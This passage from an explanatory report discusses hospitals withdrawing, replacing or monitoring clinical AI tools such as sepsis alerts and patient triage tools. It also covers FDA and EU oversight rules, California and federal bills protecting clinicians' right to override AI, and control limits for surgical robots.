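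The hospital probably lost little protection, because this sepsis model missed two thirds of cases in an independent test. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model gave patients with sepsis higher scores than other patients 87% of the time. For predictions from before treatment began, it did no better than chance. Switching off an alert that mostly reaches doctors who already suspect sepsis loses little. But neither paper on the shutdown measured whether patients with sepsis waited longer for treatment while the alerts were off.

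Neither paper names a replacement for the alert, so doctors and nurses presumably went back to recognising sepsis without it. Wong and colleagues' data run until 25 April, which suggests that the model kept calculating scores in the background. Keeping the model running while its alerts are off is a good approach, because the hospital can still see how many alerts staff would have received and use that to decide when to turn them back on.

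Finlayson and colleagues divide responsibility for catching such failures between clinicians and a hospital committee. Clinicians report when the model's predictions don't fit their judgement, or when something about their patients or practice has changed. The committee monitors the model and looks for causes that clinicians can't see at the bedside, such as a software update that alters the definition of a variable. It also has to make reporting easy and tell clinicians what it did with their reports. In Michigan, counting the alerts would have confirmed the nurses' complaint within days, long before anyone knew which patients had sepsis.

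### Dropping, replacing or losing a tool

In 2025 Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI tool that advised patients where to seek care. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that fewer than 100 patients a month used it. In 90% of cases, the tool suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available.

As in Michigan, the AI raised too many alarms, but here the users were patients. A patient who uses the tool once can't tell that its alarms are too frequent, so only the hospital could find this fault.

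An AI device is much safer to withdraw if it has been tested alongside existing equipment. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California began using the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that following them up often revealed nothing useful. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because the alerts had no clear advantage over its current monitoring. It had kept its usual monitors running throughout, so patients did not lose any monitoring they depended on.

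Hospitals can also replace a poor alert with a better one. Cleveland Clinic tried Bayesian Health's AI sepsis tool on more than 3,330 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025) reports a tenfold fall in false alerts and a 46% rise in identified cases compared with older tools. These figures come from the hospital's own news release, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. If they are accurate, a hospital that only switched off its old alert would have missed the larger benefit of replacing it.

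A hospital can lose an AI tool for reasons unrelated to safety. For *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff two months after a department lost an AI tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. They found that guidance on hospital AI neglects what to do when funding, contracts or strategy change abruptly. Staff may rely on the tool to move urgent scans up the queue, and a contract can end too soon for the hospital to arrange another way of finding those scans.

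Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that technology leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere now design the off switch before an AI tool goes live. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for tissue samples, recommends fixed warning and stop thresholds. If performance crosses a threshold, the department investigates, and it suspends the tool if safety is at risk. After a change to the scanner, the staining or the model, the department may have to retest the tool before turning it back on. The review also recommends a rollback plan, which would let a hospital return to the previous version instead of having no AI at all.

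Someone has to monitor those thresholds. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* examines what happens when it is unclear whose job that is.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's final guidance on which software is excluded. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley.

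Software has to meet four criteria to stay outside device law:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

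The first criterion alone makes polyp detectors and X-ray readers devices. The fourth is closely tied to automation bias. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA is particularly concerned that clinicians will rely too much on software when time is short, and therefore considers independent review necessary.

Lawyers read the new guidance differently on urgent decisions. The JD Supra article states that software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language under which such software automatically failed the third criterion, but that some remains in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. National Law Review's reading is more detailed and probably closer to what the FDA will do,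 but a company with a sepsis alert can't be sure whether the FDA will regulate the alert as a device.

The guidance determines which software is a device, so it neither requires nor forbids an off switch, but it does favour software whose outputs clinicians can question. An off switch alone would not satisfy the fourth criterion, because a nurse who can turn off an alert but can't see what triggered it still can't review it. Software outside device law reaches hospitals without FDA review as a device, so the hospital's own monitoring and its power to withdraw the software matter more.

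The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to control risks in much the same order as ISO 14971, starting with a safe design and ending with warnings. To prevent use errors, they must also reduce risks from the device's ergonomics and its surroundings, and consider the users' training and working conditions.

These rules don't give clinicians a general right to an off switch. A manufacturer may provide one if the remaining risk is acceptable, but can't offer it instead of fixing an alert that is usually wrong. The usability rules also count against a switch that a tired nurse could easily mistake for the mute button. Devices that monitor a patient's vital functions must have alarms for life-threatening situations, so it would be hard to justify a switch that permanently disabled those alarms without notice.

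If a medical AI system is high-risk under the AI Act, Article 14 will also apply. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German engineering association VDE, explains that providers must treat human oversight as a risk control and verify that it works. A European standard on how to do this, EN 18229-1, was still in development in February.

| Rule | Disregarding one output | Switching the function off |
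|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Software outside device law must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations | Neither required nor forbidden |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No general rule | Permitted if the remaining risk is acceptable, but no substitute for safe design |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to do it, where appropriate | Overseers must be able to stop the system or decide not to use it, where appropriate |

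### The dispute over a right to override

A clinician who can disregard an AI output may still fear the consequences at work. According to MeriTalk, Senator Ed Markey told a US Senate hearing that some nurses can't override software without permission. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025) to protect health professionals' independent judgement when they override AI.

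The California Nurses Association and a federation of labour unions sponsored a similar state bill, AB 2575. According to a fact sheet by National Nurses United, it affirmed health workers' right to override unsafe or inappropriate AI outputs and prohibited employers from retaliating. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) adds that the bill would have stopped developers from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker had failed to override the output. This provision would have made it harder to turn clinicians into a "moral crumple zone".

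| Bill | Main provision on clinicians' judgement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2575 | Protects overrides from retaliation | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 |
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement | Newsom signed it |
| California SB 903 | A licensed professional must interpret mental health questionnaires that AI has scored | Newsom vetoed it |
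| US Right to Override Act | Protects clinicians who override AI | Went to a Senate committee on 9 October 2025 |
| Illinois HB4804 | Puts AI decision support under a registered nurse's control | Went to the House Rules Committee on 6 February 2026 |

The federal bill seems to have stalled. LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), listed no further action by the end of August 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions in California won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that the two vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

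Newsom objected that AB 2575 would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that his veto message did not discuss the liability provision. His objection has some force, since a labour official is badly placed to judge whether a nurse was right to withhold fluids. But the objection is about who decides, and a new bill could give the clinical question to a medical or nursing board.

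Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, sees a gap in AB 1979 as enacted. The law leaves judgement with the clinician, but she asks what happens when exercising that judgement means resisting a system the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Hart's case shows how that can feel on a ward, though it is a single case and he did not report being punished.

Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed one of the nurses' AI bills because its definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

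There is also a medical argument against giving each clinician control, because individual opt-outs make care uneven and can remove a tested safeguard. In the Seoul colonoscopy study, doctors found adenomas in more patients with the better AI system than without AI. If half the doctors in a hospital turned that system off, a patient's chance of having an adenoma found could depend on which doctor was on duty. The hospital would also find it harder to tell whether a fall in detection came from the model or from doctors who had stopped using it.

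This is a good argument against a personal off switch, but a much weaker one against the bills, which protect overriding. Hart refused one order, and the sepsis alert stayed on for the next patient. The difference between overriding and switching off shrinks if a clinician rejects nearly every alert, as many doctors do with drug-interaction warnings. A hospital can look for that pattern and ask why it occurs without punishing anyone for a single decision.

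Protection from retaliation can also make the AI safer. The Michigan hospital learned about its problem because nurses complained. If staff fear trouble for disagreeing with the software, they may follow it without complaint, and the hospital loses its earliest warning that the model has gone wrong.

### Devices too fast for a person to stop

A right to override is of little use if the device acts faster than a clinician can react. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, distinguishes three kinds of control over medical AI. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and waits for a person before continuing. Under supervisory control, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With no control, the person can't intervene in time.

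The chapter's example of the last kind is a robot for eye surgery. If its instrument moves at 2 millimetres per second and the surgeon needs a quarter of a second to react, the instrument travels half a millimetre in that time, about twice the thickness of the retina. The surgeon may also not know exactly what the robot is doing, so a sudden intervention could cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

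For such devices, the chapter proposes continuous oversight and periodic review of past results, for single patients or groups. Manufacturers could do this as part of their clinical follow-up after a device goes on sale.

Periodic review protects future patients but not the patient being operated on, and it needs many cases to detect a rare fault. If a fault injures one patient in 500, a hospital that reviews its first 100 operations has an 82% chance of finding no injuries. If 20 such hospitals pool their results, they can expect about four injuries among 2,000 operations, which is enough to raise suspicion, but only after those patients have been hurt.

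The robot therefore needs protection that works during the operation, such as fixed limits on force and depth that the AI can't exceed. The surgeon should also keep the decisions that don't require fast reactions. RAPS describes hybrid devices, in which a person controls some functions and not others. A surgeon could decide whether to use the robot, when to start, and whether to pause it between steps, while the robot controlled the fine movements.

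A stop button may still be useful during a movement if the patient shifts or the robot starts on the wrong spot, but pressing it must not simply cut the power. The manufacturer has to work out whether it is safer for the instrument to freeze or withdraw, which may depend on how deep it is in the eye.
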